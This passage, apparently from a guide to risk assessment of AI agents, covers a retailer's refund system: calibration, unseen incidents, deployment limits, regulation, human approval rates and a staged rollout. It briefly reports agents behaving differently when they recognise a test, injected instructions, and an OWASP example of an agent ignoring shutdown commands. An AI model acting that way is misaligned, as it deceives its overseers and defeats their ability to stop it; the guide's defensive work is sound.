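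Nobody can observe r directly. The testers can search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. A better method is to run each case in two versions, one obviously artificial and one realistic. If breaches rise from one in 1,000 in the artificial version to eight in 1,000 in the realistic one, the retailer should not assume that the rate can go no higher.

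The bias probably affects rates of unauthorised actions more than rates of hallucination. An agent that recognises a test can decide to wait for approval, but recognising the test won't by itself correct a delivery date it has misread. The agent might check its work more carefully, though, so measured hallucination rates could also be somewhat too low.

The strongest check before launch is to let the agents process live emails while staff still make the real refund decisions. Staff can then compare the agents' decisions with their own. If the agents get 1.5% wrong on live emails after getting 0.5% wrong on past ones, the retailer should use the higher figure and look for what changed.

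### Do higher scores predict more or worse incidents?

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. About one in ten risks given a 10% chance of occurring in a month should occur in that month. If an assessor makes 40 such forecasts and 12 of the events happen instead of about four, the assessor's probabilities are too low.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. For each one, the assessor subtracts the stated probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Here are two assessors' forecasts for the refund system's first month:

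| Event | First assessor | Second assessor | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 wrong refunds | 10% | 40% | No |
| A payment without the required approval | 95% | 60% | Yes |
| A false refund rule in memory | 5% | 30% | No |
| An attack that opens another customer's record | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.026 | 0.165 | |

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The first assessor did much better, although four forecasts are too few to rule out luck.

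Researchers have tested a security score in this way, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) from FIRST. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS updates its estimates daily, using data such as the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS answers and any public attack code. EPSS leaves out the harm an attack would do and the safeguards at any particular company. FIRST does not publish the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can compare the predictions with events but cannot reproduce them.

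*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the system, grouped flaws by predicted probability and compared each group's predictions with the share that attackers later exploited. The two generally matched within the margin of error. The model still could not pick out every dangerous flaw. Half of the exploited flaws had a predicted probability of 5.7% or less, although the median for all flaws was much lower, at 0.8%.

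*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports a Brier score of 0.0162 for a later version and calls it very low. Low scores are easy to get when events are rare, so the score should be compared with a baseline. If attackers exploited 2% of flaws, a forecaster who gave every flaw a 2% chance would score 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 without knowing anything about individual flaws. A score of 0.0162 would be 17% lower than that. If attackers exploited 5% of flaws, the baseline would be 0.0475, and 0.0162 would be 66% lower. The retailer should report the same comparison for its own forecasts.

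No published study appears to have tested a risk score for agents against later incidents. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated their maturity levels and propose a study to do so. They also describe CLEAR, a combined score for business agents, which had a correlation of 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This shows that the score matches expert opinion, but the experts could be wrong. Syed and colleagues call the severity ratings in their 2026 framework their own "illustrative assessments", not validated risk scores. OWASP calls one of the constants in AIVSS provisional.

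The nearest test covers AI systems in general, not only agents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared its severity score with the recorded costs of 87 past incidents. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is some evidence that the score reflects harm. The comparison cannot show whether the score predicts which systems will have an incident, because it included no systems without one.

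EPSS is easier to test than a score for agents because thousands of companies run the same software, each flaw has a public identifier, and 30 days is long enough to see many attacks. The refund system is unique, and its most serious failure should be very rare. The chance of seeing no large leak in five years is 30% if the monthly chance of one is 2%, and 74% if the monthly chance is 0.5%. Five years without a large leak would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly.

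The retailer can test its forecasts sooner by predicting more frequent events that come before a leak, such as hidden instructions reaching the Reader's summary or the Decider trying to open a record from another case. If the assessor expects five such attempts a month and the logs show 50, the estimate for leaks is probably too low as well.

### Incidents that go unseen or never happen

Comparing scores with incidents works only if someone notices the incidents. A customer who receives a stranger's address may delete the email without reporting it. Suppose the retailer forecasts six misdirected emails a month and receives six complaints, so the forecast looks correct. Staff then read a random sample of 2,000 of the month's 20,000 outgoing emails and find three misdirected ones, which suggests about 30 in total. On that estimate, customers reported only a fifth of them, and the forecast was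 five times too low. With only three found in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about six to 88, and the retailer would need a larger sample to narrow that range.

Unreported incidents also distort comparisons between systems. A company with good logs can record more failures than one with poor logs, even if its agents are safer. Public databases also favour dramatic cases, because small errors, such as a refund of £40 instead of £30, rarely make the news. An assessor relying on such a database would overestimate the typical harm and underestimate how often failures happen.

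Successful safeguards cause the opposite problem, as they can make a correct warning look wrong. Suppose a company has ten agents with high scores, which would cause a total of 20 incidents a year without safeguards, and ten with low scores, which would cause two. The company adds safeguards only to the first group, and these prevent 95% of its incidents. The high-scoring agents then have one incident a year and the low-scoring agents have two. Anyone who compared the scores with the incidents would conclude that the scores were worse than useless, even though the company had used them to put the safeguards in the right place.

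To allow for this, the retailer should save the scores from before and after each safeguard, with the dates. It should compare actual incidents only with the later score. It can check the earlier score by counting what the safeguard stopped. If the payment tool refuses four unapproved payments in a month, the forecast of four breaches was right, even though no money left the company. Some safeguards leave nothing to count. For example, once the Decider can open only the record for the current case, the logs may no longer show which other records it would have opened. The retailer could keep measuring that by leaving the old access in place on the test copy, where it can do no harm.

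## Deciding whether and how to deploy

A risk score settles nothing until someone has said how much risk is too much. The retailer should set its limits before testing starts, because a team that has spent months on a project and already knows the results will be tempted to set the limits just above them. Suppose the directors agree on four:

- at most a 1% chance a month of losing more than £1 million
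- no payment above £200 without approval
- at most £10,000 a month in wrong refunds
- at most £20,000 lost to any one repeated error before someone stops it

The system has to meet each limit separately, because an average can hide an intolerable risk. The four entries in the register scored 15, 12, 10 and 9 on the matrix, an average of 11.5. If the retailer cut the three lower scores to 4 and did nothing about the leak of customer records, the average would fall to 6.75, but the retailer would still have a 2% chance each month of losing £2 million.

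The retailer can deploy the system if even the upper end of each estimate is within its limit. If a result exceeds a limit and a change to the design could fix it, the retailer restricts the system and tests it again. If no affordable change would be enough, the retailer does not deploy the system.

Sometimes there is too little evidence for any of these. The estimate for wrong refunds, £6,000 a month, is within the £10,000 limit, but its range goes up to £11,000. If the retailer ran another 2,000 past cases and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to between £3,700 and £9,300, and the system would pass. The retailer has to add the new results to the old ones, because a team that discards each failed test and runs another will eventually pass by luck.

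OWASP lists four ways to treat a risk: mitigate, transfer, accept or avoid it. Transferring a risk, for example through insurance, shifts only the financial loss. An insurer might pay the retailer's costs after a leak, but strangers would still have the customers' addresses.

### What governments advise

In joint 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether another solution, such as dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed.

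The agencies also recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and withdrawing both if the agent fails. One of their scenarios shows why a single check at launch is not enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without triggering an alert.

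IMDA is more permissive. It asks organisations to weigh each use's risks against its benefits, limit those risks through design and then deploy gradually. It accepts that constant human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. At Dayos, which sorts its IT requests in this way, 60% of tickets go through without an engineer, 30% need an engineer's approval and 10% are off limits to the agent. A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the automated tickets, all of which involve actions that staff can reverse.

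The two positions differ mainly on whether good controls can make a sensitive task acceptable today. Both favour staged rollouts and human approval for actions that are hard to undo. IMDA, too, warns against using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

Many users have already gone further than either would recommend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that in practice let the agent run nearly any command. These figures cover programmers' use of a coding agent rather than agents in payment systems, and widespread use does not show that the practice is safe.

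### What the EU AI Act requires

If the retailer serves customers in the EU, it also has to check the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

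Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. Ordinary refunds don't appear to fall under Annex III, but the same agents probably would if the retailer let them decide which customers could buy on credit. If a private company's high-risk system is already in service when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly.

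Other duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. These include making sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, so the retailer should say so in the Payer's emails. The amended Act also softens the duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

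For the retailer, the most demanding legal assessment is still the data protection impact assessment, which does not depend on the AI Act's timetable.

### Which safeguards change which score

A safeguard should lower the score for the part of the risk that it affects. The table shows five, with what each leaves untouched.

| Safeguard | What it mainly lowers | In the refund system | What remains |
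|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Impact | The Decider can open one customer's record per case | That record can still leak |
| Fixed destinations | Likelihood of a leak | The Payer can email only the address on file | The address may be out of date |
| Reversible actions | Impact | Payments wait until the next day, so staff can cancel them | Nobody can recall an email |
| Approval steps | Likelihood | A person approves refunds above £200 | Errors that the approver misses |
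| Automatic cut-offs | Impact | The payment tool stops at a daily total | Losses too small to reach the total |

Being able to reverse an action helps only if someone notices the error in time. Holding payments for a day would not reduce the loss from a false refund rule that staff discovered after three weeks.

Cut-offs have a similar gap. Suppose the retailer normally refunds £40,000 a day and sets the cut-off at £60,000. A fault that made every refund £200 would cost about £133,000 a day, so the payment tool would stop it on the first day. A false rule that added £4,000 a day would never reach the cut-off. A second cut-off could count refused actions instead of money. Anthropic's coding agent returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

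Ordinary software can enforce every safeguard in the table except the approver's judgement. IMDA recommends enforcing the approval requirement itself in the system where possible.

### How often people catch an agent's errors

The retailer's early estimates were based on approvers catching 15 of the 20 errors a month among its larger refunds. Recent studies suggest this catch rate is optimistic.

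Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

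People added very little to the automated check. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that it allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so the study probably understates how careful people are when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the automated check the default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

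In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that 113 people from outside the software industry were more vigilant. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked about 40%.

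The standing rules did little because people rarely committed to them. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the retailer could easily mistake an approver's confidence for a low error rate.

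Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judges for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. Even when they recognised a problem, they rarely changed their own ratings.

If the retailer's approvers caught 44% of errors instead of 75%, about 11 errors a month would get through instead of five. If they caught 13.6%, about 17 would get through. None of these studies involved refunds, so the retailer should measure its own rate by planting wrong requests, with the payment system set to block them whatever the approver decides. If approvers caught 30 out of 50 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%.

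In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get worse at oversight as they do it. Repeated approvals reduce attention, and people who see a system's answer first are more likely to agree with it. Over time they also lose the skills they would need to spot an error. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but the decline in Anthropic's study fits the argument.

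Asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not a study of real reviewers. In the refund example, if the retailer lowered its threshold to £100, approvers would see 6,000 cases a month, including 60 errors at the same 1% error rate. If they caught less than 25% of those errors, they would catch fewer than the 15 they were supposed to catch at the old threshold.

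For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners said that how closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what the consequences could be and how much time they had. The researchers recommend making it clear whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

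The retailer can apply this by having approvers work out the refund before they see the Decider's figure. It can also limit how many requests each person handles. Its 2,000 approvals a month come to about 95 per working day, so two approvers would have fewer than 50 each. The figure of 50 comes from a different task and is only a starting point. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

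### Who approves the release

OWASP proposes a senior governance board that decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows and sets the minimum controls for each level of risk. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classifies each system as High, Moderate or Low risk. The classification determines how much testing the system needs and whether a release committee must approve it before it goes live.

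A small retailer could combine these bodies in one meeting, as long as the team that built the agents does not have the only vote. The committee should not rely on AIVSS scores alone, because they would send nearly every system to the fullest review, and that many reviews could tire the committee. The minutes should name the person who accepted each remaining risk.

### The decision on the refund system

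The original design breaks three of the directors' four limits, and the estimate for wrong refunds is too uncertain to show that it meets the fourth. The retailer therefore changes the system and repeats the tests, because the old results do not apply to the new design. The results in the table are invented.

| Risk | Limit | Original design | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than £1 million | 1% chance a month | 2% | Software opens only the record for the case; emails go only to the address on file | 0.1%, by the engineers' judgement |
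| Payment above £200 without approval | None | About 4 a month | The payment system refuses it | None in the tests |
| Wrong refunds | £10,000 a month | £6,000, or up to £11,000 | The payment tool checks prices and delivery records | £3,600, or up to £6,300 |
| One repeated error | £20,000 | £120,000 | Memory notes expire after three days | £12,000 |

A leak can still happen, but it would now normally expose only one customer. If 3,000 new attack attempts produce no leak, the chance of a leak in a month with the expected 100 attacks is at most about 10%, and the entry's matrix score falls from 15 to 6.

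The limit on memory works only if the agents cannot copy an expiring note into a new one. The retailer therefore also stops them from storing refund rules and requires them to read the rules from the policy file, which only authorised staff can edit.

The directors accept the remaining £3,600 a month in wrong refunds. Having a clerk spend three minutes on each of the 18,000 unreviewed refunds would take 900 hours and, at £20 an hour, cost £18,000, five times the loss it could prevent. This comparison leaves out wrongly refused claims, so any customer the agents turn down can ask a clerk to look at the case.

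The restricted system still reads personal data and sends money, which goes beyond the Australian Signals Directorate's advice. The retailer is free to depart from that advice, but the directors should record that they did so and why.

They approve a rollout in three stages:

| Stage | Cases handled by the agents | Checks by clerks |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 5%, or 1,000 | Every refund, before the money leaves |
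| Next two months | 25%, or 5,000 a month | A random 1,000 a month |
| After that | All 20,000 a month | A random 500 a month |

Software picks the first 1,000 cases at random. Starting with the easiest cases would be safer for the customers involved, but the error rate on those cases would be a poor guide to the error rate on the rest.

The directors also decide in advance what will stop the rollout:

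- The agents send one customer's data to another.
- The payment system pays more than £200 without approval.
- Clerks find 11 or more wrong refunds among the first 1,000.
- Approvers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

One event is enough to trigger either of the first two rules, because it would show that a software control had failed. The third rule allows for chance. At the original error rate of 0.5%, the retailer would expect five wrong refunds in 1,000 cases and would see 11 or more only about 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1.5%, the third rule would stop the rollout about 88% of the time. It would usually miss a rate just above the directors' limit of about 0.8%, so the retailer needs the larger samples from the second stage before it expands to all cases.

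Even if the first month passes without leaks, the rate at full volume could still be 60 leaks a month, so the retailer should not relax the email restrictions on that evidence.

The payments manager stops the system by revoking the payment key. OWASP describes a trading agent that ignores shutdown commands until staff cut its network connection, so the retailer should not rely on telling the agents to stop. The retailer also needs enough trained clerks to take over, because a two-day stoppage at full volume would leave them with more than 1,300 refunds to process by hand.

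Approval lasts only until the system changes. OWASP calls for reassessment when the agents, tools, models, memory or outside connections change materially, when a significant new kind of attack is discovered, and at scheduled reviews. If the provider replaces the model, the retailer should repeat its tests and return to 5% of cases, even if the new model scores better on every published benchmark.
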